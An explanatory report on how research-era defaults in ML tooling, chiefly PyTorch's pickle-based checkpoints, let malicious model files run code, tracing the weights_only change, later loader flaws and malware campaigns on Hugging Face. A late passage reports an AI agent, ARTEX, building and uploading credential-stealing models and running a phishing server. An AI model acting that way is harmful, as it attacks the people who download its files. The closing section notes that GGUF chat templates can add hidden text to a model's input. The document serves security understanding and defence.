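# How open machine learning research culture produced insecure defaults in model tooling

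## Why machine learning tools were built for trusted colleagues

Much of the software for building, storing and running machine learning models began in university and company research groups, whose members wrote it for their own experiments and then gave it away. By default, several of the most popular tools ran any code in a downloaded file or executed any command they received over a network. These defaults saved time among colleagues, but when the tools spread to people who put them on the open internet, attackers used the same defaults to break into those people's machines.

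### From a training run to a download

Caffe is a framework, a library of ready-made parts for describing, training and running neural networks. Yangqing Jia created it as a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley. By 2014 Jeff Donahue, another of its developers, had used it to train CaffeNet, a near copy of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. During training, Caffe runs small batches of labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, after each batch so that it classifies photographs more accurately. Anyone who has the trained weights can run the model without repeating the training.

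Training runs are long and machines crash, so frameworks save snapshots, called checkpoints, from which a researcher can resume. A checkpoint holds the model's weights at some point in training, and often other training state as well. Turning objects in a program's memory into a file is called serialization, and loading the file back is called deserialization. The file format matters for security because Python, the language most researchers use, has a built-in format called pickle whose files can contain instructions that run when someone loads them. In *Caffe*, Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) instead chose Google's Protocol Buffers, a data-only format.

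A researcher today would probably do much of this work in a notebook, a web page for writing code, running it a piece at a time and seeing each result underneath. A server program runs the code, either on the researcher's laptop or on a bigger machine elsewhere. Large jobs go to a compute cluster, a group of networked machines that share the work. Notebooks and clusters tend to hold credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) because the code needs them to fetch data.

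In September 2014 the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center, or BVLC (2014), packaged CaffeNet and other models in a common format for sharing through its Model Zoo. Each package contained a description of the network and a readme file with the web address of the weights. Contributors could keep the weights wherever they liked, including on Dropbox, according to the Caffe project's instructions. A script downloaded the file and compared it with a fingerprint in the readme. This check catches a damaged download or a file that someone has swapped on the host, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest contributor, who supplies both the file and the fingerprint.

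Other researchers could then fine-tune CaffeNet, starting from its weights and training it further on their own tasks. The Berkeley group also ran a public demonstration that classified pictures sent in by visitors. This is the job of a serving framework, which is software that loads a model and answers requests to it over a network. The zoo resembled later model hubs, which are public sites such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

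### What researchers asked of one another

None of this sharing was routine in 2007, when sixteen researchers called for it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. In *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) complained that few researchers published the code behind their papers. In one survey of the journal's authors, about a third said that the systems they had described were unavailable. Anyone who wanted to build on such work had to rewrite the program from the description, which could take months and often failed because the paper left out important settings. Open code would let others check results, compare methods fairly and find errors sooner, and it would let newcomers start without first redoing the work of established groups.

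Sonnenburg and colleagues saw the obstacle as mostly a lack of academic reward for software. Their example was a well-known method whose paper had 766 citations while its software had 78. *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), a blog post by someone who helped prepare the track, argues that resources follow academic recognition, so software needed its own peer review and citations. The journal would therefore review software as it reviewed papers. The proposed criteria covered novelty, clarity of design, freedom from proprietary parts, range of platforms, documentation, and speed and memory use against rival programs, but not security. The guidelines did ask for robust software, but Sonnenburg and colleagues used "robust" to mean largely free of bugs and tolerant of incorrect input, with helpful error messages, which addresses users' honest mistakes rather than deliberate attacks.

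Sharing trained models came next, for much the same reasons. Jia and colleagues wanted to spare others "costly re-learning" and give new research a warm start. An early version of the Caffe documentation describes the model zoo's purpose as "to lower the friction of sharing these models". At first the Berkeley models were licensed for academic and non-commercial use only. The group later released them for unrestricted use, citing in the accompanying legal note the university's mission "to disseminate knowledge and tools as broadly as possible without restriction".

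NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, began in 2019 to expect, but not require, code with accepted papers that reported experiments on new algorithms. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4%. They cite an earlier attempt to reproduce 255 papers, which succeeded for 85% of results when the original authors helped and 4% when the authors did not reply. Some of that gap may be due to selection, since authors confident in their results were perhaps more willing to answer. Still, checking a result should not depend on an author answering email, and published code helps with that.

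NeurIPS also made authors fill in a reproducibility checklist. It covered links to the dataset and to downloadable source code with all its dependencies (the other software it needs), as well as error bars, the number of runs and the computing equipment. No item concerned whether the code was safe for a stranger to run. Reviewers were unlikely to find out either, because they often didn't look at the code. In the reviewer survey, they reported 5,298 times that a paper came with code and 2,255 times that they had looked at it. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful, and Pineau and colleagues acknowledged that they had no conclusive evidence that the checklist improved papers.

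The practice spread anyway. Papers with Code's *Releasing research code* listed five things a complete code release should have, including pretrained models, and found that projects with more of them tended to have more stars, the approval marks on the code-sharing site GitHub. Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* announced that the list would be part of code submission at the NeurIPS 2020 conference. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language-processing conferences, based its own checklist largely on the NeurIPS one. The questions at ICML, another large conference, are less demanding, and ICML (2024) accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer. The current NeurIPS code of ethics (NeurIPS, 2026) asks researchers to consider whether applications could open security vulnerabilities once deployed. That concerns finished products,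 whereas a graduate student who downloads somebody's code to check a result needs it to be safe on the first run.

In June 2019 PyTorch (2019), the project behind a widely used Python framework, launched PyTorch Hub, arguing that published code and trained models still left users with too many steps to work out for themselves. With the hub, a single line of code fetched the code from a contributor's repository, ran it and returned a working model. Another option fetched the contributor's latest version, so that users would have "the freshest available models". The maintainers screened what they listed. They reserved the right to reject low-quality models, and they turned away models trained on private data because the hub was for open research. Their announcement does not discuss what a malicious contributor might do.

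### The laboratory as the lock

These norms developed in workplaces where people mostly wrote code for themselves or close colleagues. Sonnenburg and colleagues distinguished code for private use, "either alone or within a small research group", from code for the public. They wrote that some disorder is tolerable in private code but can make the same program nearly useless to outsiders. Most research code starts out private. It may only need to work until the paper is published, and its few users know each other and can ask the author in person when something goes wrong.

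Developers also assumed that users meant well. Anyone with a GitHub account could edit the Caffe wiki where users posted their models, and a joking note on its front page read "so use this power only for good". The maintainers promised to look over the pages from time to time, but the wiki's security otherwise depended on users' good intentions.

The assumption that tools would run on private networks is harder to document, because the statements of research norms hardly mention networks. Evidence that toolmakers relied on a firewall has to come from the tools themselves, such as Ray, a system for running programs across a cluster, which shipped with no login. The assumption is at least natural for someone whose notebook server runs on a laptop and whose cluster sits behind a university's network controls.

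Relying on the surrounding environment for security can be sensible. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the source of much of the security field's vocabulary, accepts that a computer sometimes needs no protections of its own, because a code of ethics, contracts, ignorance or "barbed wire fences" may be enough. A research group whose members know each other and work behind a firewall has several of these protections. Someone who downloads the group's software doesn't get them, and can't tell from the program's behaviour that its design relied on them.

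### Insecure defaults and bugs

A default is what a program does when its user changes nothing. It is insecure if it leaves that user exposed, whether or not the software has a bug. Defaults here include the choice of a file format and the absence of any login.

The 1975 paper also gives the standard for judging a default. Saltzer and Schroeder called it the principle of fail-safe defaults and credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system refuses everyone except the people its owner has allowed in. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that owners notice mistakes sooner under this rule. If a notebook server refuses every visitor until its owner sets a password, and the owner sets it up wrongly, the owner cannot get in, notices within a minute and fixes it. If the server instead admits everyone except those the owner has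 blocked, and the owner forgets to block the outside world, the server still works normally, so the owner has no reason to check it until a stranger has already got in.

Authentication means checking who sent a request before acting on it. If a program that runs code, such as a notebook server, skips this check, strangers can run any code they choose on the machine. Security specialists call this remote code execution. A file format that can carry instructions may give an attacker the same power when a victim downloads and opens the file.

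A bug is behaviour the programmer didn't intend. If a coding mistake lets people log in with an empty password, everyone agrees that this is wrong, and fixing it takes nothing away from honest users. A program designed and documented to have no login page is working as intended. Adding a login will break the scripts of people who relied on direct access, so the makers may reasonably question the change. Such cases fit awkwardly into the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs. A maker who denies that the behaviour is a flaw can dispute the entry, and a company working through its list of urgent repairs may skip it. The two kinds of weakness can also combine, because a bug that only a logged-in user could normally exploit is open to anyone who can reach a program without logins.

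The distinction between a bug and an insecure default weakens one of the usual arguments for open source. Sonnenburg and colleagues cited the saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which may well be true of bugs. But thousands of people can read the line of code that sets an insecure default and see nothing wrong, because the line does what its author intended.

Openness is compatible with security. Saltzer and Schroeder listed open design among their principles because a protection should depend on keys or passwords, never on attackers' ignorance of how it works. By that principle, publishing a notebook server's source code is good security practice, provided the server doesn't let every reader of that code run commands on it. They also wanted protections to be easy to use, so that people would apply them routinely, and they offered all their principles as warnings rather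 than absolute rules. A researcher who left out a login because colleagues would only have switched it off had a reasonable case, at least while those colleagues were the only users.

### The causal claim

Research culture is to blame for the break-ins only if the norms of open research produced the insecure defaults and those defaults led to the break-ins. Either could be true without the other.

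Strong evidence that research norms led to insecure defaults would be a developer's own words from the time, explaining that a setting was there to make sharing easy or that users could be trusted. A record of maintainers keeping the setting for convenience after someone pointed out the danger would be stronger still. Finding the same defaults in software with no research background would count against the link, and there is some reason to expect this. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, many of the most widely used commercial data-processing systems in 1975 had no means of stopping a determined user from reading everything on the machine. Commercial haste and programmers' ordinary habits could explain insecure defaults without any influence from research culture.

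Caffe is also an awkward case for the claim. Its developers called themselves "strong proponents of reproducible research" and shared their models as freely as anyone, yet they stored the weights in a data-only format. So a norm of sharing does not force anyone to use a dangerous format. Jia and colleagues praised the format they chose, Protocol Buffers, for its small files, speed, human-readable version, and good support in both C++ and Python. They did not list safety, which seems to have been a side effect of wanting files that worked in more than one language. This fits a weaker version of the claim, in which the norms gave toolmakers no reason to prefer a safe format, and whether they ended up with one depended on what else they wanted. That version is more plausible, though one framework is limited evidence.

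The claim that insecure defaults led to break-ins is stronger if the attackers used the tool as it shipped, against victims who had changed no settings, and if such attacks largely stopped once the maker changed the default. It is weaker if the victims had turned off a protection that was on by default, or if the attackers used a bug or a stolen password and would have succeeded without the insecure default. Records of actual break-ins are stronger evidence than laboratory demonstrations, because security researchers have their own reasons to publicise what an attacker could do with a setting.

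## Pickle files as the standard format for model weights

Unlike Caffe's developers, PyTorch's developers chose to save models with pickle. A PyTorch checkpoint therefore includes a small program, and loading the checkpoint runs it. Until January 2025, PyTorch's default settings did not limit what that program could do. By then, PyTorch was the main framework for developing models, and pickle was the usual way to share trained models.

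### How loading a file can run a program

A running program holds its data as objects, such as numbers, lists and tables. Pickle saves these objects to a file as instructions for rebuilding them. *Never a dill moment* (2021), a guide to the format by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the file as a compiled program for the Pickle Machine, a very simple computer simulated inside Python. The machine runs the instructions in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top.

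Suppose the object is a list containing the number 1, the character "2" and a lookup table that pairs 3 with 4. The instructions put an empty list on the stack, then the 1 and the "2", then an empty table, then the 3 and the 4. The next instruction stores the 3 and 4 in the table, and another moves the 1, the "2" and the table into the list. At the stop instruction, the machine returns the top item on the stack, here the finished list, to Python.

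This example is harmless, but pickle files can be dangerous because the machine can also call functions, even though it can't do arithmetic, repeat a step or choose between two paths. Lists and numbers aren't enough to rebuild every object, so a programmer who defines a new kind of object can also specify a function that rebuilds it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor, the array of numbers in which frameworks keep weights. The tensor's rebuilding function reads the numbers from another file. When someone saves the tensor, pickle writes the names of the function and the file into the instructions. When someone loads it, one instruction imports the function and another calls it.

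Whoever writes a pickle file can make it call any function that Python can import, including ones that run operating-system commands, because the Pickle Machine doesn't check that the function has anything to do with models. The function runs outside the Pickle Machine, with all the permissions of the user who loads the file. Importing a module can be enough to run code, as Trail of Bits points out, because Python executes a module's code on import. All of this happens while the file loads, before the user runs the model.

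Only a small part of a PyTorch checkpoint needs to be a program. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) explains that, since version 1.6, the save function has written an archive in which one file holds the pickle instructions and separate files hold the blocks of numbers. A large checkpoint is therefore almost entirely plain data, and the danger comes from the short set of pickle instructions for putting the blocks together.

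Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores tensors as raw numbers with a description, instead of pickle's instructions for rebuilding them. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), each file begins with a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes the tensors in JSON, a plain-text data format, and the numbers follow. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the program that reads the file uses only its own code to find each tensor and load it into memory. The program can also load one tensor without reading the rest. A bug in that program could still cause trouble, though Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the format.

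### Why researchers used it

Pickle comes with Python, so a researcher can save an experiment without installing anything or designing a file format. It can save almost anything, including what a training run needs to resume, such as its current step and the state of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) compared what nine formats can store. PyTorch's save function could store a model's architecture, weights and training state together, while safetensors could store only the weights.

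PyTorch wrapped saving and loading with pickle in two functions, torch.save and torch.load, each of which takes one line to call. Developers built specialised libraries for images, speech and text on top of PyTorch, and many of these libraries used its format too.

PyTorch's documentation recommends saving a model's state dict rather than the whole model object, then rebuilding the model from its source code. A state dict is a table that matches the name of each part of the model to its tensors. The stated reason is compatibility, so as with Caffe's choice of Protocol Buffers, the safer practice was chosen for reasons other than safety. Loading a state dict requires almost none of pickle's features, but for years torch.load let these files use all of them.

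Pickle is a general Python tool that programmers of every kind use, so its danger did not come from research culture. Python's documentation warns: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." A laboratory that reloads its own checkpoints follows this rule without trying, but a researcher who downloads a model runs the same torch.load line on a stranger's file, probably without thinking of it as doing anything different.

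### The first warnings and remedies

Trail of Bits wrote to the maintainers of PyTorch and PyTorch Hub on 25 January 2021 with its concerns about sharing models as pickle files, and recommended a safer format. The maintainers replied two days later that they would consider adding more warnings. They explained that they screened PyTorch Hub models but did not run background checks on publishers or carefully audit the code for security, and that users were responsible for making sure other people's models were trustworthy. Trail of Bits found this insufficient and published Fickling, a tool that decodes a pickle file without running it. It also called moving away from pickle "relatively straightforward for most frameworks", which looks optimistic in light of later events.

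This exchange is fairly good evidence that the norms of open research are to blame. Outsiders pointed out the danger, but the maintainers kept the default and left users to decide which files to trust. However, the account is second-hand and doesn't record whether the maintainers were also worried about breaking existing files.

Hugging Face started safetensors to let people share weights in a format that could not run code. It later wrote that running malicious code from a pickle file had been "an acceptable risk when ML was still budding" but would become unacceptable as open sharing grew central to the field. By the end of 2022, people had uploaded malicious files to public repositories, and HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) described three recent examples.

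In November 2022, PyTorch 1.13 introduced its own remedy, a torch.load option called weights_only. With the option on, PyTorch reads the file with a restricted version of the Pickle Machine that cannot import arbitrary code named in the file. It builds only the objects, and calls only the functions, on a short allowlist, which covers state dicts of ordinary tensors and some basic types and which users can extend. The option was off by default for more than two years, so during that time it protected only people who already knew about the problem.

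### The new default in PyTorch 2.6

Turning the restriction on for everyone would break existing files. PyTorch warned users of the change from version 2.4 onwards. *BC-Breaking Change*, posted on the project's forum by the developer mikaylagawarecki on 4 November 2024, announced that the restriction would be on by default in the nightly test builds and in every release from version 2.6. State dicts of ordinary tensors would load as before. Files containing a whole pickled model would fail to load unless the user switched the restriction off, and NumPy arrays (Python's standard arrays of numbers) and special kinds of tensor would need additions to the allowlist.

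The announcement cited a recent incident at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, to show why the old default was unsafe. According to mikaylagawarecki, an intern had attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting code into model checkpoints. If so, the attacker belonged to the kind of trusted group for which the old default was supposed to be adequate.

PyTorch released version 2.6 on 29 January 2025. The release post called the new default an "important security improvement measure" and acknowledged that it broke compatibility. Anyone whose file no longer loads gets an error message with two options. They can switch off the restriction, which "will likely succeed" but can let the file run any code, or they can add the missing functions to the allowlist by name. The message says to do either only if the file comes from a trusted source. It would be hard to improve the message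 much, but the first option is quicker for a researcher who wants to run the model soon.

Some developers made that choice for their users. *Fix* (gimdonghui, 2025), a small patch to a copy of a speech library, turned off the restriction so that the library would work with PyTorch 2.6. The patch is dated 21 March 2025, less than two months after that version of PyTorch was released.

### Flaws in the restricted loader

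In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even when the user had turned on the weights_only restriction. OSV (2025), a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists this flaw as CVE-2025-32434, published on 18 April 2025. The person who found it said in the GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* entry that the project's documentation treated the option as safe. The flaw therefore exposed even users who had turned on weights_only because they knew the default was dangerous.

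PyTorch had already fixed the flaw in version 2.6, the same release that changed the default, so users who had upgraded by April had both protections. Other software still used older versions. The developers of vLLM, a popular serving framework, had turned on weights_only to fix a malicious-model problem of their own. Averlon's *CVE-2025-24357 Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0*, which reproduces the vLLM advisory, explains that this fix did not work with older versions of PyTorch, including 2.5.1, the version users got when they installed vLLM by following its manual.

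Another flaw became public on 27 January 2026. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) credits Ji'an Zhou with finding that the restricted loader didn't properly check some of the instructions in a file, or whether the declared size of a block of numbers matched the data. An attacker could use a malicious checkpoint to corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The advisory rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10. PyTorch had fixed the flaw in version 2.10, released six days before the disclosure.

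Both were bugs, and no honest user needed the faulty behaviour. They still matter to the choice of format because a restricted loader interprets instructions that a stranger wrote, so its developers must get a good deal right, whereas a safetensors reader has no such instructions to interpret. The maintainers seem to agree. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6, recommends safetensors as the safest format and describes weights_only as secure "to our knowledge" but with a significantly larger attack surface. The current documentation adds that the option does not stop a file from crashing the program or exhausting its resources, and that memory corruption might still be possible.

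### What PyTorch adopted in 2026

In April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation (2026), the Linux Foundation body that hosts PyTorch, announced that safetensors had joined it as a hosted project. The announcement concerned who runs safetensors, not which format PyTorch uses. The project's trademark, code repository and governance moved from Hugging Face to the Linux Foundation, while Hugging Face's two core maintainers continued to lead the work. Hugging Face said it was working with the PyTorch team so that safetensors "may be used within PyTorch core". In the foundation's press release, safetensors' maintainers called the move a step towards using a safe format everywhere by default, which implies that the default had not yet changed.

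According to PyTorch's page on saving and loading, dated May 2026, torch.save and torch.load "use Python's pickle by default". PyTorch 2.8 added safetensors support in 2025, but only to the tools for saving checkpoints of models spread over many machines. PyTorch has also continued to extend the restricted loader. Version 2.14, released in September 2026, lets users apply the same restriction to Python objects that machines send one another during training.

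### How many shared models use pickle

Casey and colleagues examined the 4,023 most-downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024 and identified the format of each model file from its bytes. Of 22,834 files, 59% were in formats they class as unsafe. That figure overstates pickle's share because it also includes NumPy files and ONNX, an exchange format based on Protocol Buffers. Their attack on ONNX files worked only if the victim also ran a command stored in the file's notes. Pickle and the formats built on it account for 8,609 files, or about 38% of the total, and torch.save had written most of those.

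Kellas and colleagues counted repositories instead of files. At ten dates over about two years, they used file extensions to identify the formats in every Hugging Face repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month. At the last date, in March 2025, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories held at least one pickle model. This doesn't show a rise from 38%, because a repository with many files counts even if only one of them is a pickle.

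People downloaded repositories containing pickle models more than 2.1 billion times a month, but about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, so the pickle file may never have been opened. The 400 million or more monthly downloads from repositories with only pickle models are a firmer measure of pickle use. Those repositories included 29 of the 100 most-downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. Downloads of pickle models were still rising when the measurements ended, but PyTorch 2.6 was only about two months old by then, so the study can't show how its new default affected the habits of people who publish models.

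Hugging Face wrote in April 2026 that safetensors was the default format for distributing models on its hub, and the developers of large language models such as Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 had released their weights in it. But *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) still treats pickle on model hubs as a growing problem. Kellas and colleagues describe one way pickle returns. Someone fine-tunes a model that came in safetensors, then uploads the result with an extra pickle file that records the training settings. That file may be unsafe to load even though the weights are safe.

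### What the old default was worth to its users

To find out how much the new default would break, Kellas and colleagues examined the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. They decoded the models in 1,426 of them with Fickling and checked the functions each model called against PyTorch's allowlist. In 219 repositories, or 15.4%, at least one model called a function that the restricted loader would reject. Users downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in the final month. Many of the rejected functions came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers.

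A smaller experiment tested the loader directly. The researchers collected 252 models they judged harmless, from 16 libraries, and tried to load each with weights_only on. The loader rejected 95 of them, nearly 38%. This is much higher than 15.4% partly because the researchers chose libraries that define their own kinds of model object, which an allowlist made for PyTorch's own objects is more likely to miss. The larger survey is therefore the better guide to popular pickle models in general.

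All 95 failures came from four libraries. Two are versions of the YOLO software for recognising objects in images, one processes speech and one processes text. The restricted loader rejected every model from those four and accepted every model from the other twelve. The new default therefore did not affect most users, but it stopped users of a few popular libraries from loading their models. A library's developers can hardly leave it broken, and the quick fix is to turn the restriction off inside the library.

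The text-processing library flair has a model that finds names of people and places in English text and has been downloaded more than a million times. The model's instructions tell users to load it with flair's own function, which disables the restriction that PyTorch now applies by default. These users have to rely on Hugging Face's scanner, which marks parts of this harmless model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was safe by reading through its operations and then the library's source code, which most people won't do. PyTorch has a setting that forces the restriction on everywhere, even when a library tries to disable it, but the flair model doesn't load with that setting.

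Kellas and colleagues' own tool, PickleBall, makes a separate allowlist for each library by analysing its source code to find the functions its models need. It loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, against 157 for PyTorch's loader, and both blocked all 84 malicious ones. Making the list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and the checks slowed loading by around 2%. The improvement suggests that much of the breakage came from using one list for every library. But PickleBall still rejected a fifth of the harmless models, including about 70% of those from the newer YOLO library, and the researchers had to edit some libraries by hand before they could analyse them. Ohayon and colleagues object that the complicated set-up limits how widely it can be used.

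### Whether users can be expected to trust the right files

PyTorch's security policy still takes the position the maintainers gave in their 2021 reply, that users must judge for themselves whom to trust. It states that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code. It advises users to run such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage, and to check where any accompanying code came from. PyTorch does not count any of the dangers described in this part of the policy as vulnerabilities in its software.

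This view has some merit, because a new kind of model needs new code to run it, and people who try one often run its author's Python code too. A safe format for weights therefore protects them only in part. Programmers also install strangers' software every day without expecting Python to check that it is safe, and a framework's maintainers cannot vet the more than 1.8 million models on Hugging Face.

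People obtain models differently from programs. They pick a name on a hub, perhaps because it has many downloads, and a library fetches and opens a file that supposedly contains numbers. Nothing in that process prompts them to decide whether to trust the file, and the library's developers may have already decided for them, as the flair example shows. Trail of Bits observed that many users have no training in computer science, let alone security. Even a user who picks an honest author is not safe, because an attacker can alter a legitimate model's file while the published source code still looks harmless. Under the same policy, loading an untrusted checkpoint without the restriction "MUST never be done", but before version 2.6, torch.load applied the restriction only if the user requested it.

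The survey is also evidence against the idea that models have to be programs. In 1,207 of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories, no model called anything outside PyTorch's allowlist. These models were plain weights that didn't need a format able to run code, so the old default exposed users to strangers' code with no benefit. The maintainers' argument fits the other 219 repositories much better.

Up to version 2.10, PyTorch Hub by default gave only a warning before downloading code from an unfamiliar repository. Since version 2.11, it has asked the user to confirm before running code from any repository not on a trusted list.

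## Malicious models uploaded to public hubs

PyTorch tells users to load only files they trust, but on a model hub they usually know nothing about the person who uploaded the file. They have to judge by a name, a description and signs that other people have used the model, all of which criminals faked in 2026.

### What users see before they download

The name of a Hugging Face repository gives the publisher's account, then the model. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a tool that removes personal details from text, is at openai/privacy-filter. Only the account name identifies the publisher, and anyone can open an account and name a repository after a famous model. The publisher also writes the description, called a model card. The hub adds counts of downloads and of likes from other accounts, and its list of trending models shows newly popular repositories to people who weren't looking for them.

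A model's download count on Hugging Face measures requests rather than people. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for certain files in each repository, by default a small settings file, including requests that only check a file's details without fetching it. For GGUF, a single-file format for running language models on one's own computer, each file counts separately, so someone who copies a whole repository can add several downloads at once. These rules do not distinguish between requests from a thousand people and a thousand identical requests from one program.

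The hub accepts files without holding them back for review. Each upload or change triggers a malware scan, which can take a few minutes, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A second tool, Picklescan, lists the functions that a pickle file would import and compares them with a blacklist of dangerous ones. The hub also displays results from outside companies' scanners. If a scan marks a file as unsafe, users see a warning, and the hub advises the repository's owner to remove the file. This advice is useful to an honest researcher, but an owner who uploaded the file to infect people will ignore it.

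### Demonstrations and doubtful cases

In 2024, the software company JFrog was scanning every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports about 100 malicious models. About 95% of them used PyTorch, according to the news summary *Some Models Pose Security Risk*.

The figure of 100 probably overstates the number of attacks. JFrog described the models as carrying "real, harmful payloads", but the same article attributes most of the "malicious" code to researchers and bug hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws. One such model opened the calculator on a Mac.

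A model from a new user called baller423 was more worrying because it would have given a remote server control of the machine of anyone who loaded it. The server's address belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, so the uploader may have been a researcher too. After that model disappeared, JFrog found the same code under another account, with a different server address and a note telling people not to download it. JFrog let one of these servers connect to a decoy machine full of fake secrets, but nobody sent a command before the connection dropped a day later. Hugging Face blocked another model from the second account after users reported it as dangerous several times. JFrog took these reports as a sign that the model had harmed users.

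The security company ReversingLabs reported two more pickle models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025 and published its findings in February under the name "nullifAI". Both would have given a remote server control of the user's machine, and the hub's scanners had marked neither as unsafe. Hugging Face removed them in under 24 hours and improved Picklescan. ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a method because they didn't imitate any popular model. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them as uploaded. One was named ballr7, which resembles baller423, though ReversingLabs does not connect the two.

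The uploader's intent is just as unclear in a case from March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository that posed as a version of Qwen2, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It held no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that gave control of the user's machine to a rented server in Singapore. People or programs had downloaded it 108 times in three days. The account was named LQCTestingSpace, so the upload could have been a test. But unlike a harmless demonstration that opens a calculator, a file that gives someone else control of the machine is an attack on everyone who loads it, whatever its author intended.

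### Fake models made for profit

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in late April 2026, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. On 7 May, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the company's researchers found malicious code in a fake Privacy Filter repository that had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The main change was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. The malware worked only on Windows and failed silently on macOS and Linux. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

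By then it had reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, or nearly four downloads a second. HiddenLayer considered the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strong for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names in one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The evidence for the downloads is indirect, because nobody has published a record of where the requests came from, but whoever created hundreds of fake accounts to like the model probably inflated its download count too. The number of real victims is unknown and could be a tiny fraction of 244,000.

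Some of the same fake accounts followed a user who had uploaded six other repositories on 24 April, named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. All six contained a nearly identical script. HiddenLayer also found signs of a link to a campaign on npm, a site where programmers share JavaScript packages. If the link is real, the attackers went wherever people run strangers' code and had no special interest in machine learning. Victims ran the script themselves because a web page told them to, so the attack needed neither pickle nor any insecure default.

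The next large campaign began in September 2026 and targeted servers with graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Pluto Security, another security company, found 31 malicious repositories across seven accounts, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026). The repositories were disguised as small Qwen2 models of the kind engineers use to test a server. If the user had turned on trust_remote_code, a setting that lets a model run its own Python code, the malicious code started before any weights loaded. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

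Together the repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, and one of them accounted for 28,412 by 28 October. This time there is some independent evidence of the downloads' effect. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably in one compute cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. So the campaign reached real servers, but $5,000 looks small for anything like 28,000 infected machines.

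Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts after complaints. Within days another 19 repositories appeared. A later version could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run programs, and take over the host machine. By 31 October, when Antipov's report appeared, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but another account still hosted a copy.

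On 24 November, JFrog traced a fake Llama model to an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) identifies the agent as ARTEX, a hacking tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. ARTEX built and uploaded a model that stole credentials from any machine that loaded it, then tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the test sent the agent's own API key and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog's researchers could read them. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights.

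Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim. The campaign was smaller than that number suggests, since only two of the repositories were the models and, judging by their names, nine were tests and two were for storing stolen data. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent, but an innocent experiment seems unlikely because the leaked data showed that the agent was also running a phishing server, a site for tricking people into giving up their passwords.

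The first of the two models carried its malicious code in both Python and pickle files. PyTorch's default since version 2.6 would have blocked the pickle files but has no effect on the Python files.

### Trojans in a format without pickle

Malicious models have also been uploaded as GGUF files, which users might have thought safe because the format doesn't contain pickle's instructions. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports on a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub, carried out on 26 November for a project called Malspark. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

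Besides the weights, a GGUF file usually contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The software that runs the model applies this template before every reply. Common programs such as llama.cpp prevent the template from running operating system commands, but it can still add text to the model's input that the user never sees in the chat window.

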